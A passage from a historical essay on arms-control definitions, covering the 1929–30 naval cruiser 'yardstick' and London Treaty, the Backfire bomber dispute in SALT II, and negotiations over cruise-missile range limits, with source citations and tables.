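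Stimson preferred to settle the principles before the experts met because he feared that an early meeting would cause conflict within and between the two navies, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). Meanwhile, Jones and the Board used their own formulas to assess British offers. Braisted reports that they kept the weights from the British, so MacDonald spent most of the summer bargaining over a measure he had not seen.

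MacDonald's first offer, on 29 July, was 15 heavy and 45 light cruisers for Britain, and 18 heavy and 20 light for the United States. Stimson rejected it. MacDonald compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who each serve dinner in a dish that only the host can eat from. By early September he had reduced the British figure to 50 cruisers totaling 339,000 tons, but he still wanted to limit the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, while the General Board wanted 21.

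MacDonald's reason mainly concerned Japan. He calculated that if the United States built all 23 of its heavy cruisers, Japan could claim 70 per cent of that number, or 16, which was one more than Britain would have. Japan had asked for a 70 per cent share in 1921 but got 60. With 18 American ships, Japan's claim fell to 13, and he hoped to talk it down to 12. The yardstick compared only two fleets at a time, so it could not solve a problem involving three.

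On 11 September Hoover called the Board to the White House and had its secretary, Captain Ghormley, apply the formula there. Using only age and displacement, Ghormley calculated that the United States would need 21 heavy cruisers, its ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers and five new light cruisers to equal Britain's 50 cruisers. The gun factor valued a 6-inch gun at nearly as much as an 8-inch one, so adding it only reduced the number of new light cruisers from five to four and a half.

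Hoover asked whether the figures were correct. The officers said they were, and he took this to mean that the Board agreed the figures represented parity. That afternoon the Board said it had only confirmed the arithmetic. Price, who reconstructs the day from Ghormley's memorandum, cannot explain why the admirals had not made this clear at the meeting. That evening the admirals largely gave way and accepted 21 heavy cruisers with five new light ones. Stimson later recalled Jones dismissing the yardstick as camouflage.

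That left the two governments three heavy cruisers apart, and the gap remained when the naval powers met in London in January 1930. According to Fanning, Stimson and MacDonald agreed on 3 February that a yardstick was impossible. The Americans then accepted 18 heavy cruisers in return for a larger allowance of light ones.

### What the London Treaty did instead

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into two classes at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches and gave each navy a separate allowance in each class. A parliamentary print held by the National Library of New Zealand gives the maximum numbers of heavy cruisers, and the treaty text, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, gives the tonnages.

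| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches), maximum number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

Britain had proposed the separate classes in 1927, and the General Board had opposed them because it feared having to build small ships. But the United States got more heavy cruisers than Britain, and the British total was a little over half of what Jones had calculated at Geneva.

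Ignoring age, the American and British allowances are equal only if a ton of light cruiser is worth about 68 per cent of a ton of heavy cruiser. At Jones's figure of 96 per cent, the British allowance is larger by about 13,500 tons. The delegates did not have to settle whether the allowances were equal, since the treaty fixed them directly.

The treaty kept one exchange rate. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each one, which values a ton of light cruiser at about 66 per cent of a ton of heavy cruiser. The figure seems to come from simple subtraction, since all three swaps would give the United States 338,998 tons, almost exactly Britain's 339,000, and 15 heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain. The United States could therefore choose between its own mix and a near copy of the British one. That made it harder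 for American critics to argue that Britain had got the better allowance, though they could still complain that neither choice suited American needs.

The treaty accommodated Japan by delaying American construction. It limited Japan to 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, as in the old ratio, and 70 per cent in light cruisers. But the United States agreed to complete only 15 of its heavy cruisers before 1936, and the limits ran only to the end of that year. Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage was 72 per cent of the tonnage of those 15 ships, so Japan could cite that ratio while the United States cited the 60 per cent limit.

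### Did the formula help anyway?

Nobody adopted the formula, but it may have restarted the talks, and Braisted credits it with bringing the two governments back to negotiation. Dawes quotes Gibson as recalling that at Geneva the Americans could never fit Britain's minimum demands into 400,000 tons. Two years later, MacDonald could announce that he accepted parity before anyone had worked out what it meant in ships, and Hoover could accept a larger British total without conceding that the American fleet would be weaker. By 18 July MacDonald was writing, in another letter that Dawes forwarded, that "we now only need the yardstick to make our agreement complete".

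It is hard to judge how much the formula contributed, because other things had changed too. Labour had won the British election promising naval limits and lower spending, and Congress had authorised enough heavy cruisers to give Britain a strong reason to bargain. But Lord Cushendun, the delegate of the outgoing Conservative government, had welcomed Gibson's speech in April, before Labour took office, which is the best evidence that the formula mattered in its own right.

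Cushendun, however, was welcoming a formula without any numbers in it. *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*, on the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that Dawes said publicly he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on a formula. If the Americans had sent Jones's 0.96 to London in July, the Admiralty would probably have objected, and the leaders might have lost the weeks in which they narrowed the gap to three ships. The vagueness was useful at that stage, but it also had a drawback, because the White House meeting showed that Hoover and his admirals disagreed about what the formula's results meant.

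The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called this sort of parity "a fiction" and argued that it did not matter as long as countries honoured the Kellogg–Briand Pact, their 1928 treaty renouncing war. The General Board had less faith in the pact, and all the Board's members testified against the London Treaty in the Senate.

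## The Backfire bomber and the meaning of "strategic"

The naval powers mostly agreed on which ships were cruisers and argued about how much each one should count. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than four years about whether the Tupolev Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, should count at all.

The argument took place in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. The first round, SALT I, ended in May 1972 with a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and a temporary freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. SALT II began that November and ended in June 1979, when President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty in Vienna. Both rounds dealt with strategic weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on what "strategic" meant.

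### Two definitions

The Soviet delegation wanted to call a weapon strategic if it could hit the other side's homeland with a nuclear warhead, wherever it was based. Geography made this test one-sided, even though it sounds neutral. It would have counted America's forward-based systems, such as its nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe and Asia, but not the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, because those could not reach the United States.

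Washington preferred to define "strategic" by intercontinental range. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearings published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), Walter Slocombe, who directed the Pentagon's SALT task force, said this definition was "more empirical and reflected our alliance interests". In practice, the American definition was a list: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It was one-sided too, because it left out American aircraft that could bomb the Soviet Union from English airfields.

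The Americans had a decent reason for leaving those aircraft out. The aircraft were there to balance Soviet weapons aimed at Europe, which SALT did not limit, and the European allies firmly opposed restricting only the American side. But American officials also knew that the aircraft could strike the Soviet Union. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, records Secretary of State Henry Kissinger telling colleagues in December 1974 that forward-based systems could do "a lot of damage" to the Soviet Union in a first strike. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger answered, "I hope you will not use that argument publicly."

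SALT I put the question off by limiting neither bombers nor forward-based systems, and it allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. Croker, a US Air Force colonel, describes the higher limit as partly compensation for the American aircraft in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980). In October 1974 Brezhnev was still asking for 2,400 launchers against 2,200 for the United States, this time to make up for British and French submarine missiles. A month later, in Vladivostok, he and President Gerald Ford agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with no allowance for forward-based or allied weapons. This followed the American definition of "strategic", but the two sides had not agreed on what counted as a heavy bomber.

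### How the arguments changed sides

Right after the Vladivostok meeting, Kissinger told journalists that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber, and neither would the FB-111, a medium-range American bomber. In 1973 he had ordered the American delegation to drop an attempt by one of its members, Paul Nitze, to include the Backfire. But Senator Henry Jackson, an influential critic of the talks, wanted about 50 Backfires counted, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted all of them counted. Kissinger gave way, and in March 1975 the delegation submitted a draft treaty that listed the Backfire as a heavy bomber.

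If the Backfire had counted, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap another missile or bomber for each one it kept, because it already had more than 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers. The United States was below the limit and would not have had to scrap anything. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation by 1979, told the senators he doubted that Moscow would ever have accepted equal totals if it had expected the Backfire to count.

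Each government now made roughly the argument that the other had made in SALT I. Washington had excluded its forward-based aircraft because of their mission, but it wanted to count the Backfire because of what the aircraft could physically do. It conceded that the bomber's main missions were in Europe and at sea. Moscow had wanted to count anything that could reach its territory, but it now stressed the Backfire's mission and added that its radius was too short anyway. Slocombe admitted "some tension" in the American position, but argued that the Backfire could attack the United States from the Soviet Union itself, without a base in another country.

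Here is how three possible tests would have treated the disputed weapons:

| Test | American F-111s in England | American FB-111s at home | Backfires | Soviet missiles aimed at Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach the other side's territory, with refuelling if necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can fly between the two countries without refuelling | No | Doubtful | Disputed | No |
| Has an attack on the other side's homeland as its main mission | No | Yes | No | No |

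The mission test would have excluded the Backfire but counted the FB-111, which General Richard Ellis, head of the US Strategic Air Command, called "a strategic bomber" at the same hearing. Only the unrefuelled-range test could have counted the Backfire without counting any American aircraft in the table, and only if the Backfire could fly far enough and the FB-111 could not. According to the Defense Department history, the two aircraft had similar performance, and including one risked bringing in the other and reopening the dispute over forward-based systems. But Schlesinger thought they had "different capabilities".

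### Estimating range from photographs

An American satellite first photographed the Backfire in August 1969, at a factory in Kazan. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* explains how analysts used satellite photographs to estimate the bomber's range. By the mid-1970s the best photographs showed details smaller than 30 centimetres. Analysts could measure the Backfire against nearby aircraft of known size, calculate its internal volume, and estimate how much of that volume held fuel. They then had to make assumptions about the engines and about how high and fast the crew would fly. A bomber goes furthest at high altitude below the speed of sound, because flying low or at supersonic speed burns much more fuel.

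Engineers connect these quantities with the Breguet range equation, which for a jet cruising at a steady speed is

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

R is the range, V is the speed, and c is the rate at which the engines burn fuel per unit of thrust. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. Photographs help analysts estimate the weights and the drag, but analysts can learn little from them about the fuel burn rate c.

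An error in the fuel estimate could change the calculated range considerably. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reproduces a 1975 defence journal's estimates of 52 tonnes for the empty aircraft, 10 for weapons, 68 for fuel, and 130 for the maximum take-off weight. The fuel figure is exactly the total minus the aircraft and its weapons, so it may have been a guess by subtraction. A 1992 Tupolev fact sheet gave the real figure as 54 tonnes. Using that figure in the equation, with everything else unchanged, shortens the range by about 15 per cent.

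Careful outsiders could estimate the Backfire's fuel load quite closely. In 1977 Bill Sweetman and a colleague at the magazine *Flight International* traced a grainy photograph of the bomber in flight and estimated that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel, and that tanks too far forward would unbalance the aircraft as they emptied.

In 1976 the CIA lowered its estimate of the Backfire's range by about 1,200 nautical miles. Earlier studies had assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines performed like an improved version of a supersonic airliner's, and that the aerodynamics were ideal. New intelligence, which remains partly secret, led the agency to doubt those assumptions. The Air Force kept a much higher estimate.

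The Soviets gave their own figure for the Backfire, a "maximum operational" radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. According to *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, a January 1976 cable from Moscow, Kissinger asked what flight profile the figure assumed and how far the bomber could fly at high altitude and subsonic speed. General Kozlov simply repeated the figure. Radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, so the table treats it as half of range and lists both for every estimate.

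| Estimate | One-way range (nautical miles) | Radius (kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 5,000 |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525–4,150 | 3,260–3,840 |
| Soviet figure, January 1976 | 2,380–2,590 | 2,200–2,400 |
| Figure known after the Cold War | 3,700 | 3,430 |

The Air Force's estimate was 46 per cent too high, and the Soviet figure was about a third too low. The Soviet figure may have been true for some missions, because a bomber has a shorter radius when it carries heavy weapons, keeps fuel in reserve and flies low near the target. But nobody in Washington could check it without the measurement condition Kissinger was asking for.

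The Americans also chose their measurement conditions to suit themselves. The early Backfires had a probe for aerial refuelling, and with refuelling they could certainly reach the United States, which was the simplest argument for calling the bomber intercontinental. But Croker reports that Washington used unrefuelled figures because its own bombers depended heavily on tankers, and it wanted to keep the American tanker fleet out of the talks. The United States therefore gave up its best argument to protect its tankers, which were more valuable to it. This is better evidence of motive than exists for most arms control rules, though it comes from a later study rather than from the instructions themselves.

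The Americans assumed a one-way flight to make an intercontinental attack without refuelling look possible. Croker describes several studies that found the Backfire could barely make such an attack at high altitude if it then landed in a third country. Donald Rumsfeld, who followed Schlesinger as Secretary of Defense, went further and claimed that on such missions it could cover virtually all of the United States. Moscow quoted a radius, which assumes a return flight.

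Even an agreed range would not have settled whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber, because there was no agreed threshold. The Heritage Foundation put the usual dividing line at roughly 3,500 nautical miles. By that standard, the Backfire would have qualified even on the CIA's lowest estimate of its range. A working group in the American delegation tried to write a definition in 1975, but its debates became so bitter that the ambassador ordered it to stop. The final treaty named four existing types, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Bear and Bison, and left the criteria for most future bombers to a joint commission. The word "heavy" caused similar trouble with missiles.

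### Pressure on the analysts

Each side of the dispute in Washington accused the other of adjusting the numbers. The CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976) contains a press column that called the agency's lower estimate "politically convenient" for an administration that wanted to make a concession. George H. W. Bush, the CIA's director, sent the column to the White House with a note saying such articles made him want to "climb a wall".

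An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which had analysed the Backfire for the CIA, made a more specific accusation against the Air Force. The engineer told Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence, Major General George Keegan, had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its results. This is one person's account, retold years later. The bomber's real range supports the CIA's analysis, though the CIA's estimate could have been both correct and convenient for somebody.

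In 1976 the Ford administration also let a panel of outside experts called Team B review the intelligence on Soviet weapons. Its report, which the CIA later declassified, concluded that the Backfire "clearly possesses intercontinental capability". According to The Space Review, the panel only compared existing range calculations and made none of its own. The panel also predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfires by 1984. A committee report quoted in the CIA's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found some of the panel's technical criticisms valid, but judged that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

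The agencies disagreed less about how the Soviet Union was using the bomber. In their joint estimate of December 1976, even those that considered it a clear threat to the United States accepted that its main missions at the time were against ships and targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. Only Air Force intelligence expected some of the bombers to have missions against the 48 contiguous states.

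### From counting to promises

At Helsinki in July 1975, Brezhnev assured Ford that the Backfire could not be used against the United States, and was angry that the Americans wanted more than his word. In January 1976, Kissinger took two compromises to Moscow. One would have exempted the first 120 Backfires and counted the rest. The other would have capped them at 275 until the end of 1982, in a separate agreement that also limited American ships carrying cruise missiles. Brezhnev accepted neither. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Kissinger that the Politburo would never agree to count the bomber, because its members had approved it as a weapon for the periphery.

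Carter's proposals of March 1977 no longer counted the Backfire, and his negotiators sought restrictions on it instead. In April 1978 Cyrus Vance, his Secretary of State, asked for a steady production rate, no forward bases and limits on training. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted a freeze on the production rate but rejected other parts of the request. Soviet officials then refused to confirm what the rate was, so Moscow could later have claimed that almost any rate was the old one.

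The problem came up again in Vienna. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev read out a statement about the Backfire and handed Carter a copy. When Carter asked him to confirm that the "present rate" of production meant 30 aircraft a year, Gromyko refused to answer. The next day Carter complained that he had come in good faith, believing the issue settled. According to Croker, Brezhnev finally confirmed the figure and called it "another Soviet concession".

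The statement called the Backfire a medium-range bomber. The Soviet Union declared that it did not intend to give the aircraft the ability to operate at intercontinental distances, including by refuelling it in flight. It promised not to increase the bomber's radius enough to strike American territory and not to raise the production rate. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential. He also claimed the right to build a comparable bomber.

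### The critics in the Senate

The statement was not part of the treaty text, and its legal force was disputed. Slocombe told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that it was binding under international law and that a breach would entitle the United States to abandon the treaty. Many senators were unconvinced. They had an English version signed by Vance but by no Soviet official. When the White House added that any significant upgrade of the Backfire's range or payload would break the promise, Moscow answered that American interpretations did not bind it.

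In November 1979 the committee proposed to make ratification conditional on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. That would have settled the statement's legal status, but the critics had a better objection to its content. A draft report from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which Croker quotes, complained that Moscow had promised "not to give the Backfire capabilities the US knows the Backfire already has". The complaint was fair, because even the CIA credited the bomber with some ability to reach the United States, and its refuelling probe was hard to reconcile with a promise about refuelling.

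The production limit was clearer but still left questions. Senator Carl Levin asked whether building 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would be grounds for abandoning the treaty. The Pentagon answered that it expected an average of two and a half a month and would challenge a rate significantly above that, particularly if it lasted several months.

The draft report also warned that a force of nearly 400 Backfires could add a third to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver. A panel of the House of Representatives put the increase at 25 to 30 per cent, and dismissed peacetime assurances as worthless in a war. Defence officials replied that Soviet missiles already covered the important American targets, so extra bombers would only "make the rubble bounce". Using Backfires against America would also have weakened the Soviet forces facing Europe and the US Navy. Ellis nonetheless said that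 if he were a Soviet planner, he would insist on using them against the United States, because he thought they might be useful after the first exchange of missiles.

The simplest demand was to count every Backfire. A more elaborate amendment, which the Foreign Relations Committee rejected, would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half. Under that rule, 100 Backfires would have counted as 75 delivery vehicles, and the 75 American FB-111s as about 38. The Soviet Union was already over the limit and the United States was under it, so Moscow, not Washington, would have had to scrap delivery vehicles.

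### What the Soviet Union built

Team B forecast 500 Backfires for 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235 that year and had built just under 500 when production ended in 1993. Soviet output in the year to July 1983 was 30.5 aircraft by American photo interpreters' count, about what Brezhnev had promised even though the treaty was not in force.

The promise probably did not change Soviet plans much. The total rose from 235 aircraft in 1984 to just under 500 in 1993, an average of about 29 a year. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985, so production continued at roughly the same rate for years after any obligation would have lapsed. If the factories had spare capacity, as Ellis believed, the limit still had some value as insurance.

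The deployments mostly fitted the Soviet account of the bomber's purpose. The Space Review describes satellite photographs of Backfires at bases in the western Soviet Union, and many of the aircraft were assigned to attack American carriers. Moscow did not build up the tanker fleet that a large force would have needed for round trips to the United States, and it later agreed to leave off the refuelling probes. This evidence counts against the Air Force's view that some of the bombers had targets in the United States, though it does not show what Soviet commanders would have done in a nuclear war.

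Moscow did better on the Backfire itself. From 1981 the treaty would have allowed each side 2,250 launchers and heavy bombers, so counting 235 Backfires would have used about a tenth of the Soviet allowance. Moscow kept them out of the count in exchange for a production limit it could easily accept and a promise about range that was hard to enforce. Washington's right to build a similar bomber had little value because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs publicly rejected the idea.

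The United States gained more from the wider definition, which kept its forward-based aircraft, FB-111s and tankers outside the limits. When the senators asked Earle why he had never offered to count the F-111s in exchange for the Backfire, he said, "we did not think it was a good deal". Ellis agreed, although he would have accepted a trade involving only the FB-111s. American officials apparently cared more about keeping their own exemption than about removing the Soviet one.

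The European allies had less reason to be pleased. They had supported the exclusion of American aircraft based in Europe, but the same approach left the Soviet weapons aimed at them unlimited. A promise to keep the Backfire away from America did nothing to protect Europe. Croker quotes the complaint that "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans".

The Backfire also hurt Carter's government politically. Croker did not think it was among the major issues in SALT II, but it was much easier to explain to voters than missile payloads or warhead limits. Senators who disliked the treaty for other reasons could point to a large Soviet bomber that could reach the United States but did not count toward the treaty's limits.

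## Range limits on cruise missiles

The Soviet Union wanted to limit a new American weapon, the long-range cruise missile, while the United States was trying to get the Backfire counted in SALT II. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. Its engine runs for most of the flight, whereas a ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts. Both countries already had cruise missiles, but in June 1972, a month after SALT I was signed, the Pentagon proposed a much better kind for submarines. Versions for aircraft and ground launchers followed.

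Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980) gives a detailed early account of the negotiations. It relies heavily on newspapers and congressional hearings, and American documents released since correct it in places.

### Same casing, different range

The submarine missile was 21 inches wide and just over 20 feet long, to fit in a torpedo tube. The US Navy wanted one version to sink ships with a conventional warhead at about 740 km, and another to hit targets on land with a nuclear warhead at about 3,700 km. The two had the same outside dimensions. A nuclear warhead can be much lighter than a conventional one that can cripple a ship, which leaves more room for fuel, but satellite images can't show how the space inside a missile is divided.

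Watching test flights reveals only a little about a missile's range, because a country can end a test early. The launcher doesn't show which version it holds, because both fit the same tube. According to Huisken, the Navy's official reasons for the programme in 1974 included that it could deploy the missile covertly and that nobody could verify which version was which. A year later Admiral Holloway, the head of the Navy, told Congress that any limit short of a total ban on both versions would probably be meaningless.

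Moscow had good reason to worry about American cruise missiles. American officials claimed a ten-year lead. The new missile showed up on radar about as strongly as a seagull, flew below 200 feet, and corrected its course by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map. Officials in Washington estimated that a decent Soviet defence would cost $60 billion, nearly ten times as much as the missiles. Huisken thinks this was an overestimate, because the Soviet Union was already building similar defences against bombers. He suspects that Soviet leaders became more worried about West Germany, which might build a conventional cruise missile and later put a nuclear warhead on it.

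The Soviet Union responded by proposing to limit cruise missiles to a range of 600 km. This would have restricted the United States far more, because its new missile flew more than 3,200 km in tests and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable. But the limit would also have restricted an older Soviet air-launched missile, the Kangaroo, whose range exceeded 600 km. There was also a defensive argument for the limit, because a bomber with long-range missiles can fire them from outside the other side's air defences.

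### The missing word at Vladivostok

The Soviets thought they had won most of this at Vladivostok in November 1974. On the second day, Ford offered to count "any ballistic missile" with a range over 700 km on an aircraft as one of the 2,400 launchers and bombers each side could have. According to the American memorandum of the conversation, Brezhnev repeated the offer, including the word "ballistic", and Ford confirmed that Brezhnev had understood correctly.

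Brezhnev then made a counter-offer about bombers "carrying missiles", without the word "ballistic". Each missile with a range between 600 and 3,000 km would count as one launcher, and the two countries would ban missiles with a longer range. Dobrynin told the Americans that this was basically their own idea, except that it used 600 km instead of 700. Ford and Kissinger continued to say "ballistic". After a break, Brezhnev summed up the deal, dropping the ban above 3,000 km and again saying "missiles" without "ballistic". Kissinger promised to write it down "exactly as the General Secretary has summed it up".

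The Soviet draft, which arrived in Washington on 29 November, covered all "air-to-surface missiles" with a range over 600 km. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal warned Kissinger that this extended the rule to cruise missiles and that he must challenge it. The United States was developing a cruise missile with a range of about 3,000 km, and each bomber might carry 10 to 20 of them. Under the Soviet wording, 100 bombers with 20 missiles each would have used up 2,000 of the 2,400 limit. If only ballistic missiles counted separately, the same force would have used up 100.

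Kissinger had initialled every page of the final text, the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, when he handed it to Dobrynin on 10 December. It still contained the Soviet wording. In the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a former nuclear weapons specialist on Ford's staff called this "a colossal screw-up". He recalled that Kissinger and his deputy had suggested a few other changes to the draft, which Moscow accepted, but had not asked to add the word "ballistic".

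Huisken sided with Moscow, arguing that the air-launched cruise missile was the only new long-range bomber missile in sight, so the two leaders could hardly have meant anything else. But the former specialist recalled that Boeing and others had ideas for putting ballistic missiles on transport aircraft, and that the Air Force had recently dropped one from a C-5 to show that it would work. Huisken knew of that test but thought it had to do with finding mobile bases for land missiles.

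The memorandum, which Huisken did not have, suggests that the Americans were right about what Ford offered and the Soviets were right about the text. Ford clearly offered to count only ballistic missiles. But the text that Kissinger accepted covers cruise missiles on any natural reading, and he accepted it after his own staff had pointed this out. It is harder to tell whether Brezhnev dropped the word "ballistic" on purpose. He had used it a few minutes earlier, and Dobrynin, who knew American weapons well, either missed the difference or chose not to mention it.

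The mistake was hard to correct because the Soviet negotiators had a signed paper and would not reopen it. They also tied other issues to cruise missile limits. According to a record in the Ford Library, Kissinger told Ford in January 1976 that Moscow would not accept a rule the Americans wanted for counting multiple-warhead missiles unless it got those limits. An American plan, also in the Ford Library, would have postponed the cruise missile question and restored the missing word "ballistic" by changing the joint draft to limit "air-to-surface ballistic missiles".

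### Four years of offers

The negotiators then discussed how far cruise missiles should be allowed to fly, treating each kind of launcher separately. The table shows the main proposals Huisken reports, with miles converted to rounded kilometres.

| Date and source of proposal | From aircraft | From ships and submarines | From land |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1975, United States | 1,500–2,000 km | 1,500–2,000 km | 1,500–2,000 km |
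| January 1976, United States | 2,400 km | 1,900 km | 500 km |
| January 1976, Soviet Union | 2,500 km | 600 km | 600 km |
| March 1977, United States | Probably 2,500 km | Probably 2,500 km | Probably 2,500 km |
| September 1977, provisional agreement | 2,500 km, temporary | 600 km, temporary | 600 km, temporary |
| Autumn 1978, Soviet Union | No limit | 600 km | 600 km |

The Soviet position on land-based cruise missiles was less settled than the table suggests. At Helsinki in July 1975, Soviet officials reportedly offered to count them only if they had intercontinental range, meaning 5,500 km or more. The United States rejected the offer. Huisken is unsure why, but suspects that the Americans had not yet decided what they wanted the missiles for.

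In Moscow the following January, Gromyko maintained that the Soviet proposal had always banned land-based missiles over 600 km. Kissinger reported "a long confused debate", after which the Soviet side agreed to reconsider either allowing them up to intercontinental range or banning only those above 2,500 km. The two delegations already agreed on 2,500 km for bombers, and they also agreed on submarines. They still disagreed about surface ships, where Kissinger wanted to keep some missiles with ranges between 600 and 2,500 km.

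According to Huisken, the Pentagon and others objected to the tentative package that Kissinger took home. Carter's March 1977 proposal then allowed cruise missiles whose range was "not usually considered strategic", which probably meant 2,500 km from any launcher. Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for American studies, pointed out that this was exactly the distance from London to Moscow.

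In mid-1977 Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, which made air-launched cruise missiles much more important to the Air Force. American officials had already calculated that missiles with a 2,500 km range could not reach 20 to 30 per cent of targets in the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore asked for a limit of 3,500 km.

### How far is 2,500 kilometres?

The United States also reopened the question of what the 2,500 km figure measured. Cruise missiles rarely fly straight to the target, because planners route them around air defences and mountains. The United States wanted the limit to apply to the straight-line distance from launch to target, so that a missile could carry extra fuel for detours. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to allow enough fuel for 3,750 km (1.5 times the nominal limit), while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought 3,250 km (1.3 times) was enough.

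Suppose a missile has enough fuel to fly F kilometres, and its route is k times as long as the straight line. It can then hit a target at a distance of

D = F / k

With F at 3,750 km and k at 1.5, D is 2,500 km, as the Pentagon intended. But the owner could also fly the same missile straight to a target 3,750 km away, so an allowance for detours also puts more distant targets within range. The other side can't tell from the missile which route the owner will choose.

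The allowances look rather generous. If a missile zigzags at a constant angle θ to the direct line, its route is 1/cos θ times as long as that line, however many turns it makes. A factor of 1.3 means flying about 40 degrees off course the whole way, and a factor of 1.5 means about 48 degrees. A missile that stayed 25 degrees off course would need only about 10 per cent more fuel. (This ignores headwinds and sudden manoeuvres, which planners would also have to allow for.)

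The Pentagon may have wanted more than an allowance for detours. By August 1978 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, was reportedly insisting on an allowance of 40 per cent, which would have raised the 2,500 km limit to 3,500 km, exactly the range the Joint Chiefs had asked for a year earlier. The match may be a coincidence, but the definition would have let the United States build roughly the missile its generals wanted while the treaty still stated a limit of 2,500 km. The allowance also had a real technical justification, because a limit on distance flown would have penalised a country for routing missiles around defences.

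In the autumn of 1978, Gromyko dropped the demand for a precise range limit on air-launched missiles, which made the argument unnecessary. "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like", he reportedly told the Americans. According to one report, a Soviet fighter had shot down a low-flying target drone a week earlier, which may have made Soviet commanders less anxious about defending against cruise missiles. Kissinger speculated instead that Moscow was content to see the Americans spend money on a slow weapon suited to retaliation rather than on fast missiles that could strike first.

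### The definition in the treaty

With the 2,500 km limit gone, range still mattered because of the 600 km threshold. The signed text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), defines a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it can cover under three conditions.

The rated range is for a missile flying "in its standard design mode", which presumably means at the height and speed its designers intended. As with the Backfire, height affects range, so a missile built to fly low has a somewhat lower rated range than it would if flown high. The text does not specify the mode for any particular missile, and the country that built the missile will know far more about it than anyone else.

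Under the definition, the missile also flies "until fuel exhaustion", so its owner cannot subtract a reserve or claim that the usual mission needs only half the fuel. Finally, the missile's range is the distance along the ground from launch to impact, found by "projecting its flight path onto the Earth's sphere", so climbs and descents don't count.

The definition therefore uses the distance the missile can fly, which is the measure Washington had argued against. Even if the words about launch and impact are read as meaning the straight line between those two points, the result is nearly the same, because the definition uses the maximum, and a missile gets farthest from its launch point when it flies straight. Suppose a missile has fuel for 700 km and its planners always allow a fifth extra for detours. It would normally attack targets up to about 583 km away, which is below the threshold,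 but its range under the treaty is 700 km, which is above it.

By then the concession gave up little. Extra fuel for detours had mattered a great deal when air-launched missiles faced a 2,500 km cap, but the new American ones could fly far more than 600 km however range was measured.

Because a missile's fuel tank is hidden, the negotiators counted missiles by type. If one missile of a type could fly more than 600 km, all missiles of that type counted as long-range. A single test flight beyond 600 km was enough to classify the type this way. A country that wanted to keep a short-range version outside the limits had to give it distinguishing design features visible from outside. It was sensible to put this burden on the owner, but a country could still build a missile able to fly further than it had in tests.

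There was a similar argument over warheads. In 1977 Washington proposed a definition that would eventually have let it put long-range conventional cruise missiles on aircraft other than heavy bombers without counting those aircraft. According to Huisken, American officials later decided this was not worth the risk, because Moscow could have put nuclear missiles on its Backfire bombers and claimed the missiles were conventional. By early 1979 Washington had accepted that all armed cruise missiles would count, whatever their warheads. It had recently learned of a Soviet air-launched missile that flew about 1,200 km in tests, so it no longer seemed that only the United States could use the exemption.

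In December 1978, Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko also wanted to count unarmed drones, perhaps with an exemption for a fixed number. Huisken thinks Moscow feared that the United States would deploy long-range reconnaissance drones and quickly fit them with warheads. The final text exempted unarmed drones that looked different from cruise missiles, and it barred both sides from converting unarmed drones into cruise missiles with ranges over 600 km, or such missiles into unarmed drones.

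### What the Protocol restricted

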